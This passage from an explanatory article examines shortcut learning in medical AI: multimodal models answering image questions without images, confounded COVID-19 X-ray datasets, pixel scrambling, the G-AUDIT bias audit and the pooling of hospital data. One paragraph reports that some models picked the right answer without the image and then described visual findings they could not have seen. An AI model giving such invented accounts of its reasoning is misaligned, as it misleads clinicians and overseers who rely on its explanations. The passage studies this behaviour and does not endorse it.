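Removing the whole image also leaves no patch. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with six general-purpose models that accept both text and images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 under the title *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA, named after medical journals. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. For a further test, the researchers chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image.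 The preprint reports these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | 175 image-dependent questions, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 68 | 87 | 83 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 65 | 85 | 75 | 37 |
| OpenAI o3 | 81 | 67 | 85 | 83 | 38 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 76 | 66 | 81 | 78 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 37 | 70 | 69 | 3 |
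| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33 | 25 | 38 | 33 | not given |

A model can get a high text-only score without using a shortcut, because a good case description can be enough for a diagnosis. This seems to be true of many JAMA questions. The scores in the last column are more suspicious, because random guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it often refused to answer without the image, which is arguably the best response.

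Some of the other models' success could come from memory, since many benchmark questions are public and may have been in their training data. But another of the tests suggests that memory isn't the main explanation. Gu and colleagues kept the right answer and replaced the wrong ones with irrelevant options from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell from 38% to 20%. A model that had memorised the answer should still have picked it. GPT-5 seems instead to have used the original set of options, perhaps because some were more plausible than others for that kind of question. When GPT-5 was also given the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, as one would expect when the wrong answers are easier to rule out.

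Changing only the order of the options lowered GPT-5's text-only accuracy by 6 points, which the researchers interpret as reliance on position. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy by 5 points, which they suggest may be partly chance. The 6-point drop may also be partly chance, since it amounts to only ten of 175 questions.

The swap test by Gu and colleagues comes closest to editing a chest drain in an image. In 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They conclude that the models rely on learned pairs of images and answers. This may partly explain the drop, but a model that ignored the new images would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so the models followed the new image about half of the time. The researchers acknowledge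 that the new images may also be harder to interpret. Clinicians' scores on the swapped questions would help separate difficulty from reliance on familiar pairs.

Explanations from the models do not reliably show what the models used to reach an answer. In some cases, a model chose the right answer without an image and then described visual findings it could not have seen.

The tested models were already several generations old when the journal published the study. A different *Nature Medicine* study, described in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The percentages from Gu and colleagues therefore can't be taken as estimates for current models, and they found that newer models did somewhat better under their stricter tests. The models' age is a weaker objection to the findings about the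 benchmarks. If the options give away part of the answer, a stronger model may guess better without the image, as GPT-5 did compared with the more cautious GPT-4o. A newer model could show improvement most clearly on the swap test, provided that the altered questions are not in its training data.

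## COVID-19 X-rays: when the sick and the healthy come from different sources

When COVID-19 appeared, few X-rays of the disease were available to train models. Researchers gathered positive X-rays wherever they could, including from figures in scientific papers, and took negative ones from large collections hospitals had already released. Zech and colleagues had deliberately made pneumonia common in X-rays from one hospital and rare in those from another to see what a model would learn. The imbalance in the COVID-19 datasets was unintended and more extreme. Most or all of the X-rays from one source were positive and all of those from the other were negative, so a model could use almost any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

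DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this *worst-case confounding*. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease. The researchers cite six COVID-19 papers whose models were trained on such data, and point to similar combinations of sources in work on CT scans and other diseases. They published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, but the figures below come from the 2020 preprint.

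### Two datasets, each tested on the other

The researchers built two datasets. They assembled Dataset I in the usual way. Dataset II was supposed to be better because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same Spanish region and the same research team had published both collections. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on new patients from that dataset and on the other dataset.

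| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source of negative films | NIH (112,120 films) | PadChest, one hospital in Valencia (96,270 films) |
| Source of positive films | GitHub-COVID, from journal figures and websites (408 films, 312 of them positive) | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the Valencia region (1,596 films, all positive) |
| Internal AUC | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

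DeGrave and colleagues say that models trained on Dataset I lose half their performance in the external test. If performance is measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5, the loss is about 47% for Dataset I and 60% for Dataset II.

A model could get these internal scores without using the lungs. By the formula for the AUC from the hospital alone, a model that only recognised the source would score 0.9996 on Dataset I and 1.0 on Dataset II. Dataset II is slightly worse in this respect because the GitHub-COVID collection in Dataset I includes 96 negative films. Dataset II's two sources are more alike, but the networks could evidently still tell them apart. The two collections came from different periods, and only one covered several hospitals.

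The researchers checked three other possible causes of this large drop. Complex networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, so they trained two simpler kinds of model, whose external AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.70. The main networks were trained to recognise 14 other conditions alongside COVID-19, but training them on COVID-19 alone didn't close the gap. The third possible cause was a difference in labels. Films that appear in journals probably show signs of COVID-19, whereas many Spanish patients were positive on a laboratory test and may have had clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, models trained on Dataset II had an external AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.70, a difference within the variation between training runs.

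The result also doesn't depend on one model that happened to train badly. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models, because randomness in training means the same procedure can produce different models.

Worst-case confounding, where every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, also rules out some obvious remedies. Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular approach, trains a network to find features that can't be used to predict an image's source. In this case, those features can't be used to predict the diagnosis either, because each source contains only one diagnosis. Matching also fails, because there are no healthy patients from the same source as the sick ones.

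### Heatmaps, translated films and swapped markers

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients. It gradually blends a COVID-negative training X-ray into the X-ray being examined, adds up how much each pixel changes the prediction along the way, and averages the results over many starting X-rays. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers. On X-rays from GitHub-COVID, they also highlighted arrows and other annotations that appear nowhere else in the data. The image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart stood out too, although radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19.

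Heatmaps of medical models often miss the diseased area. The researchers suspected that the heatmaps were right and the models were ignoring the disease, though other researchers have taken the mismatch as a reason to distrust the heatmaps. To test the heatmaps, they took 100 films that a model had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels that were most important according to the heatmap with pixels from an average positive film. This changed the prediction significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The heatmaps therefore pick out pixels that affect the model's predictions, though the test can't show why those pixels have an effect.

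The second method was CycleGAN, an image-to-image translation system. It trains one network to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse, while two more networks learn to distinguish the fakes from real films. Training also requires that translating a film there and back return the original, which limits unnecessary changes. The changes that remained showed what separates the two groups. CycleGAN made the lungs whiter when it added COVID-19 and darker when it removed it, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

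This describes the data but doesn't directly show what the diagnostic models used, which might have been only the lungs. The researchers therefore ran those models on the translated films, and the diagnoses reliably changed. The models must have relied largely on features that CycleGAN changed, but because it changed lungs and markers together, this test can't show how much they relied on each.

Editing one feature at a time can. In one pair of films, the researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative patient:

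| Film | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative film, given the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 |
| Positive film, given the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 |
| Another negative film, shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 |

The marker alone raised the negative patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The positive patient's probability fell only from over 99.9% to 98.8%, so other features must have kept it high. Moving the shoulders imitated a difference in how patients stood in the two sources and raised the second negative patient's probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%.

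As a control, the researchers swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their P values, none of the random patches lowered the positive film's score as much as editing the marker did, and only four in 1,000 raised either negative film's score more than the deliberate edit did. These results come from individual films, so they show that a marker can change a prediction greatly, but not how often it decides the diagnosis.

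### Shortcuts that survive the external test

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even the external AUCs may be too high, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back, still had AUCs of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. A diagnostic model could therefore use either feature as a shortcut on the external dataset too.

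Whether that would help it depends on the direction of the correlation, which we can work out from the study's description of its data. Front-to-back films, which are common with bedside machines, make up 58% of the Spanish positive collection and 5% of the negative one. Classifying by this feature alone would give an AUC of 0.77 on Dataset II. In Dataset I the correlation is reversed, with 26% in GitHub-COVID and 40% at NIH, so the same rule would score about 0.43. The age difference also reverses. Patients in the positive collection are on average ten years older than the others in Dataset I and four years younger in Dataset II.

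Only sex differs in the same direction in both datasets. The share of men is 8 percentage points higher in the positive collection each time, but predicting from sex alone would give an AUC of just 0.54. Patient positioning may matter more. The researchers found that the difference in positioning carries over between the datasets, though they don't say how much of the external AUC it could explain.

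They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance comes from signs of COVID-19. This seems fair for the models trained on Dataset II, which kept only about 40% of their above-chance performance on the external test, and some of that may come from positioning. The conclusion is less secure for the models trained on Dataset I, which kept just over half. An external score can also be too low if a shortcut reverses between datasets. A model that had learned both the signs of disease in the lungs and the front-to-back rule from Dataset II would score worse on Dataset I than it would using the lungs alone, as the model from hospital A did on the reversed test set in the worked example.

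### A diagnosis from scrambled pixels

Hiding the lungs is a more direct way to find out how much a model can do without them. The simplest method is to black them out, as *Mask of Truth* did with other chest X-rays, but a black patch the shape of the lungs still shows how large they are. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, instead moved every pixel of an X-ray to a random position. This removes the shapes of the lungs, shoulders and any markers, and leaves only the histogram, which is the number of pixels at each brightness.

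A neural network trained and tested on scrambled X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection still had an AUC of 0.80. The same kind of network scored 0.99 on the intact X-rays and 0.64 on X-rays from the researchers' own hospitals in Toronto.

The difference in brightness seems to have been mostly specific to the public collection. COVID-19 can make the lungs whiter, so the histogram may contain some trace of the disease, but if that were the main clue, the network should also have worked on scrambled films from Toronto, where its AUC was 0.53. The drop from 0.99 to 0.64 is harder to interpret because the two sets of negative films differed. Those in the public collection were normal, whereas those in Toronto came from people who had tested negative for COVID-19, some of whom presumably had another lung disease. Such patients would be harder to tell from COVID-19 patients even for a model that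 used only the lung regions.

Some researchers remove everything except the lungs from the X-rays. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The heatmaps then agreed with the areas that radiologists consider important, but they still found signs of bias from the databases. This is understandable, because contrast and image processing affect the lungs as much as the rest of the film.

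### Estimating an external score without another hospital

Ong Ly and colleagues used scrambling to predict how well a model would do at a hospital whose data they didn't have. They assumed that signs of disease lie in the arrangement of the data, such as the shape of a shadow or the order of words in a sentence, and that whatever a model can learn without the arrangement is probably peculiar to the place that collected the data. The procedure has three steps:

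1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure its internal AUC.
2. Train a new model of the same type on scrambled data, with a fresh random order every time it sees a case, and measure its AUC on scrambled test cases.
3. Subtract whatever the scrambled model achieved above chance from the ordinary model's AUC:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{estimated}}=\text{AUC}_{\text{ordinary}}-\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{scrambled}}-0.5\right)$$

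For COVID-19 this gives 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69. The paper reports 0.68, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The actual external AUC was 0.64.

The researchers tried this on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. They scrambled the time order of electrocardiograms (ECGs) and lung sound recordings. In hospital discharge summaries, they scrambled the order of the words and of the letters within each word. The table leaves out two models they trained on combined X-ray collections.

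| Training data and external test | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, tested on NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert X-rays, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert X-rays, tested on NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
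| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Internal AUCs were on average 0.20 higher than external ones, which the paper's summary reports as 20%. The method's estimates were on average 0.04 too low. This average slightly understates the error, because estimates that were too high cancel out some that were too low. The average absolute error was 0.05.

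That is still much better than trusting the internal score, but guessing 0.68 for every model would have missed by only about 0.06. The comparison is a bit unfair, since nobody would know in advance to guess 0.68, and one bad estimate accounts for much of the method's error. Without the ECGs, the method misses by 0.03 and the constant guess by 0.06. For the model trained on CheXpert, the uncorrected internal score was closer to the truth than the method's estimate.

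The ECG result probably shows where the central assumption fails. One of the two conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages. Scrambling an ECG in time destroys the shape of the heartbeat but keeps every voltage, so a real sign of the disease survives and the method counts it as bias. The model trained on scrambled ECGs also scored 0.60 on scrambled data from the other hospital, higher than any other model trained on scrambled data. The average across all datasets was 0.52.

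The best evidence for the method in general is that scrambled models had an average AUC of 0.73 where they were trained but 0.52, close to chance, elsewhere, so most of what they learned was local. In the CT scans, such a clue may come from the scan settings. Ong Ly and colleagues think that doctors who suspect scarring of the lungs order a scan with settings chosen to confirm it, while other patients get a general one. The settings affect the brightness of the whole scan.

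### Scoring the recorded attributes

Scrambling gives a single number, which doesn't show which clue is responsible. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, presents G-AUDIT, an audit that ranks possible clues by name before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It scores every attribute recorded in the dataset, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year, in two ways. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. *Detectability* is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute is a potential shortcut only if it scores high on both.

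Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of moles from each of two skin clinics. The first is a cancer clinic, where 60% of the moles are malignant and the staff place a ruler beside each one. The second is a general clinic with a different camera and no rulers, where 10% are malignant. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the diagnosis $Y$,

$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),$$

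where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Overall, 35% of the moles are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.93 bits. Once we know the clinic, the average entropy is 0.72 bits, so the clinic has a utility of 0.21 bits. The ruler has the same utility, because it appears at one clinic and never at the other.

The clinic is also easy to detect from either the ruler or the camera. If the staff cropped out the rulers and both clinics used the same camera, the clinic would be harder to detect, but its utility would stay at 0.21. If both clinics had the same share of malignant moles, the clinic's utility would be zero and the rulers would do no harm.

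Utility can be measured from the records alone. To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues split the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute from the image, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

A network could guess the clinic by diagnosing the mole, so the researchers train separate networks on the malignant and the benign images. They don't split the data by outcome when the data influence the outcome rather than the reverse, as when hospital records are used to predict death. Among patients who died, someone without injuries is more likely to have had a serious disease, so looking only at deaths creates a link between injury and disease that doesn't exist among patients in general.

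The researchers applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, after dropping images with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

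An image's height and width can reveal which camera or clinic it came from, but they contain no information about the skin itself. The researchers had already resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the networks must have recognised the original dimensions from other traces. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but didn't help with the diagnosis. Age helped somewhat, though it was hard to detect. An audit limited to demographic bias would have checked age, sex and skin colour and missed the top three attributes.

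A utility of 0.05 is less negligible than it sounds. The researchers adjust the scores so that an attribute identical to the diagnosis gets 1.0. On that scale, a yes-or-no mark that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time would score about 0.05, given equal numbers of malignant and benign moles.

To judge how much harm such an attribute could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an obvious artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model at each level. They then tested each model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility equaled that of the top three attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than with the mark distributed as in training. This test is deliberately pessimistic, since a real clinic's camera is unlikely to coincide with the wrong diagnosis every time.

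*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method for images only, used hundreds of trained models to check that the scores identify artefacts that bias a model, including nearly imperceptible ones. The newer version also covers text and tables. In 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, the attributes that were easiest to detect included missing temperature readings, use of a ventilator and drugs such as norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. Like chest drains, these show what the staff did, but they may also be sensible evidence that a patient is close to death. Utility and detectability can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign, so the researchers leave that decision to experts.

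The first half of the audit would have been enough for the COVID-19 collections. Knowing the source removes about 90% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis in Dataset I and all of it in Dataset II, which anyone could have calculated from a spreadsheet. The second half would add nothing for Dataset II, where all the positive films come from one source and all the negative films from another. A network trained on only the positive or only the negative films would always predict the source correctly, so detectability would be perfect even if films from the two sources looked exactly alike.

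### Unrecorded attributes and unused clues

G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues say that it would have found the chest drains in collapsed-lung X-rays automatically, but the NIH collection did not record drains, which is why Oakden-Rayner had to label them by hand. The ISIC attributes in the audit don't include rulers either. If rulers appear mostly in images from a particular camera, G-AUDIT may flag the image dimensions, but it would miss rulers that doctors at every clinic add only to images of suspicious moles.

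Scrambling needs no records, and a ruler would probably change the histogram enough to be detected. But scrambling misses any clue that depends only on how the pixels are arranged, such as the vertical orientation that networks learned to use in SpurBreast. Turning an image upside down moves its pixels without changing their brightness, so a model trained on scrambled images would have learned nothing from the orientation, and the estimate would have included no penalty for it.

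Both methods can also raise a false alarm by flagging a clue that was available to a model but that the model does not use, as apparently happened with pacemakers in Jabbour and colleagues' heart failure model. Drenkow and colleagues found that highly detectable attributes were also easy to recover from the internal features of models trained to predict death. This is closer to evidence that the models used those attributes, but information in a model's features may have little effect on its predictions.

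The correction by Ong Ly and colleagues assumes that the ordinary model relies on everything the scrambled model can learn. Polak and colleagues warn against this kind of subtraction for pooled depression datasets. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on the real sign when it is easier to see than the bias, and give the example of detecting metal hip replacements on CT scans. Their correction would probably do badly on that task. Metal is far brighter than bone, so the bright pixels would survive the scrambling and the scrambled model might score almost as well as the ordinary one. The correction would then estimate an external AUC close to 0.5 for a model that could work at any hospital.

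## Adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data

In the COVID-19 collections, an X-ray's source nearly always predicted the diagnosis. Hospitals that pool their data usually differ much less than those sources did. Developers often hear that they should train on as many hospitals as they can, because a model trained on X-rays from two kinds of scanner should work better on both and has more patients to learn from.

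Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this advice on four public collections of chest X-rays. Two of them come from single American hospitals, MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital. The other two are the NIH collection and PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, in Spain's Valencia region. Diseases are much more common in some collections than in others, partly because, as Rafferty and Rajan note, MIMIC-CXR contains a disproportionate number of intensive-care patients. The table shows five of the labels:

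| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal films | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Edema | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

### One hospital against two

The researchers trained one network on X-rays from one hospital, and another of the same design on those X-rays plus X-rays from a second hospital. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. There are 12 ways to choose a first and a second hospital from four. With nine labels (seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding"), that makes 108 comparisons.

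Each network's score was its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. The four groups were the sick patients and the healthy patients at each of the two hospitals.

Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the two-hospital network had the advantage of training on X-rays from both test hospitals, while the other network trained on X-rays from only one. When the researchers randomly discarded pooled X-rays until the training set was no larger than the first hospital's own, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. Some of the benefit of pooling therefore came from having more X-rays.

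Adding NIH did harm most often, in 16 of 27 comparisons, against 12 for PadChest, 10 for CheXpert and 9 for MIMIC-CXR. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital compared with the first, the worse the result. Predictions from a regression on the disease and the ratio of prevalences correlated 0.57 with the actual changes, but a regression like this has 18 adjustable parameters and would reach about 0.40 on 108 random results. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because PadChest has a lower prevalence than NIH for seven of the nine labels, yet adding it did harm less often.

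The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a second hospital's X-rays almost always helped the networks recognise an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at recognising pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network relies less on the hospital as a clue. Similarly, in the worked example, the best rule ignores the mark if the lung sign is sufficiently stronger.

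### A correlation that neither hospital has alone

All the films in MIMIC-CXR come from one hospital, so recognising that hospital does not help a model tell which of its patients have pneumonia. The same is true at NIH. But in the combined data, a film from MIMIC-CXR is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH (6.8% against 1.3%). Combining the datasets creates this correlation between hospital and pneumonia. The joint pneumonia model of 2018 appears to have learned a difference of this kind.

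To test whether their networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, Compton and colleagues considered a simple rule that labels every patient at the high-prevalence hospital sick and every patient at the other healthy. For pneumonia at MIMIC-CXR and NIH, this rule correctly labels the sick patients at MIMIC-CXR and the healthy patients at NIH, who form the *shortcut group*. It mislabels the healthy patients at MIMIC-CXR and the sick patients at NIH, who form the *leftover group*.

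A network that starts to use the hospital as a cue should become more accurate for the shortcut group and less accurate for the leftover group. Learning more about lungs shouldn't make it less accurate for anyone. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's X-rays had done harm, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group.

The part of this test that requires accuracy to fall in the leftover group is easier to pass than it looks. The researchers applied the test to comparisons in which the worst group had lost accuracy, and in 44 of the 47, that group was part of the leftover group. The leftover group's accuracy was therefore already likely to fall, so the rise in the shortcut group's accuracy is more informative.

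Networks may also have learned shortcuts in the 61 comparisons where pooling helped. If the first hospital has very few sick patients, a network trained only on its X-rays may barely learn to recognize the disease. Adding X-rays of sick patients from another hospital can then help more than the shortcut hurts.

### Recognising hospitals from a few pixels

A network can only use this shortcut if it can tell the hospitals apart. Compton and colleagues took 90 of their disease networks and extracted the 1,024 features that each computes just before its diagnosis. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the hospital from these features, using only sick patients or only healthy ones so that the disease couldn't help. The classifier separated the hospitals almost perfectly, even when the network had trained on X-rays from neither. The same features predicted the disease with only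 70–80% accuracy, although the networks had been trained to detect it. As a check, the researchers ran the classifier on X-rays from a single hospital, where it did no better than chance.

They also trained networks to recognise the hospital from smaller and smaller squares cut from the middle of the image. A square of 8 by 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the picture, was enough to tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy in telling all four apart fell from 99.9% on the whole image to 73% on the smallest square, compared with 25% for guessing.

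A square that small in the middle of the chest is unlikely to contain a laterality marker. This is consistent with the 2018 finding that most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify NIH as its source.

None of this proves that the disease networks used the hospital to predict disease. Compton and colleagues mention that, in the hip fracture study, even the features of an untrained network tended to cluster by scanner. A disease network may therefore carry this information without having learned to detect it. But its last layer can then use the information as soon as pooled data make it useful for predicting disease.

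### Could the cut-off explain the drop?

Adding a second hospital's X-rays can also lower accuracy on sick patients even if the network learns no shortcut. A network with two outputs, like the ones in this study, normally picks the more probable answer, so it classifies a patient as sick only if the probability of disease is above 50%. The researchers report no adjustment to this cut-off. If the disease is rare in the training data, the findings have to be very strong to push a patient's probability above 50%. Adding a hospital where the disease is even rarer makes the network even less likely to classify a patient as sick.

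With MIMIC-CXR alone, the log-odds of pneumonia before looking at the film are −2.61, so pneumonia is more likely than not only if the findings are at least 14 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. When the NIH films are added, 5.1% of the pooled films show pneumonia, and the required ratio is 19 for a network that ignores the hospital. For a network that uses the hospital, the ratio is 14 for a patient at MIMIC-CXR and 75 for a patient at NIH.

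Suppose that the lungs alone would give a model an AUC of 0.85 at either hospital, and that its scores follow bell curves of equal width for the sick and the healthy. The accuracy in each group is then:

| Network | Sick, MIMIC-CXR | Sick, NIH | Healthy, MIMIC-CXR | Healthy, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MIMIC-CXR | 14.7% | 14.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Trained on both, ignores the hospital | 10.3% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
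| Trained on both, uses the hospital | 14.7% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

The low figures for sick patients are realistic, since the study's median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%. In the second row, worst-group accuracy falls from 14.7% to 10.3% without a shortcut. The objection therefore holds for the 47 drops themselves.

The test with the two groups does better. If we average the two accuracies within each group, both groups start at 57.0% and fall to 55.0% in the second row. In the third row, the shortcut group instead rises slightly from 57.0% to 57.3%, while the leftover group falls to 50.4%. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 comparisons, but they don't report how they averaged. If they counted every patient equally, a higher cut-off alone would lower the shortcut group's accuracy and raise the leftover group's, the opposite of what they found. A higher cut-off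 therefore can't easily explain the 37 comparisons, though it may explain some of the other ten.

This reasoning assumes that the disease looks the same at both hospitals. Suppose NIH's scanners make every lung look a little whiter, so that a network trained on MIMIC-CXR raises too many false alarms there. Training on NIH's X-rays would correct this, raising accuracy for healthy patients at NIH and lowering it for sick patients there, while accuracy at MIMIC-CXR could stay the same. The result would look like a shortcut even though the network had not used the difference in prevalence.

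The network in the last row of the table still ranks the patients within each hospital as well as before, with an AUC of 0.85, so the test also doesn't show that the networks became worse at diagnosis. A lower cut-off at NIH would bring its accuracy on sick patients there back to 14.7%, or higher if doctors accept more false alarms. Compton and colleagues chose worst-group accuracy because AUC doesn't reveal when a model treats two hospitals differently. That is a good reason to report worst-group accuracy, but also comparing AUCs within each hospital would show how much of the harm a new cut-off could repair.

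Some of the same researchers had earlier run an experiment with a fixed overall prevalence. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, combined films from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert so that half showed pneumonia. In training, 90% of the pneumonia films came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy films from CheXpert. With ordinary training, accuracy was 89% on new films with the same mix and 37% on films with the mix reversed. Half of the films in both tests showed pneumonia, so a change in prevalence can't explain a score below the 50% expected from guessing. But the correlation was much stronger than in most pooled datasets, and the researchers had shrunk the films to 32 by 32 pixels, which probably hid many signs of pneumonia.

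### Balancing by discarding healthy patients

If unequal prevalence creates the correlation, developers can remove it by making the prevalences equal. Compton and colleagues did this by *undersampling*. They kept all the data from the hospital with the higher prevalence and randomly discarded healthy patients from the other until the two prevalences matched. For pneumonia at MIMIC-CXR and NIH, this means keeping all of NIH's roughly 1,500 pneumonia films but only about 20,000 of its 111,500 other films.

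Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's X-rays had made results worse. But training on the balanced data from both hospitals beat training on the first hospital's data alone in only 33 of the 47. Where adding the X-rays had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded so many X-rays. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, balancing made results worse in 16% of all comparisons, down from 27%.

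The overall result is more encouraging than these figures. In Compton and colleagues' appendix, training on two balanced hospitals gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on one in about 21 of the 108 comparisons, compared with 47 without balancing. The advice to train on more hospitals is therefore much more reliable if developers also equalise the prevalences.

The cut-off also complicates this result. Discarding NIH's healthy films raises the overall share of pneumonia from 5.1% to 6.8%, so even a network that doesn't use the hospital as a cue becomes more likely to classify patients as sick. Worst-group accuracy would rise whether or not there was a shortcut to remove. A useful control would discard the same proportion of healthy films from each hospital until the overall prevalence reached 6.8%, which would leave the correlation between hospital and pneumonia intact. The comparison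 with MIMIC-CXR alone doesn't have this problem, because MIMIC-CXR's prevalence is already 6.8%.

Balancing helped most where the prevalences differed most, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was more convincing here, at 0.74. This pattern fits both explanations, because a large difference in prevalence both creates a strong shortcut and moves the cut-off a long way.

### Why equal prevalence may not be enough

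Balancing the training data ensures that the hospital alone gives no information about the diagnosis, but it may still give some when combined with the X-ray. Puli and colleagues show that this can happen when both the disease and the hospital affect the same feature of the image.

Suppose pneumonia makes a lung look one shade lighter, and so does a new scanner. A healthy lung is grey on the old scanner and pale on the new one, while a lung with pneumonia is pale on the old scanner and white on the new one. The training set has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and the old scanner took the X-rays for 70% of each group. A pale lung belongs to a sick patient 70% of the time, so the most accurate rule based on shade alone is to classify pale and white lungs as sick. This rule correctly classifies all of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, or 85% overall.

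At another hospital, the new scanner might image 90% of healthy patients and 10% of sick patients. The rule would still classify every sick patient correctly, but only 10% of healthy patients, so its accuracy would fall to 55%. Although the training data were perfectly balanced, the model's accuracy depended on how patients were divided between the scanners.

A model that could also recognise the scanner from the edge of the film would be right about everyone at both hospitals, because it could allow for the lighter shade. Balancing is thus safer when the film fully reveals where it came from. Puli and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on the features $r(x)$ that a model extracts from a film $x$. In balanced data, the hospital $h$ must add nothing to what those features say about the diagnosis $y$:

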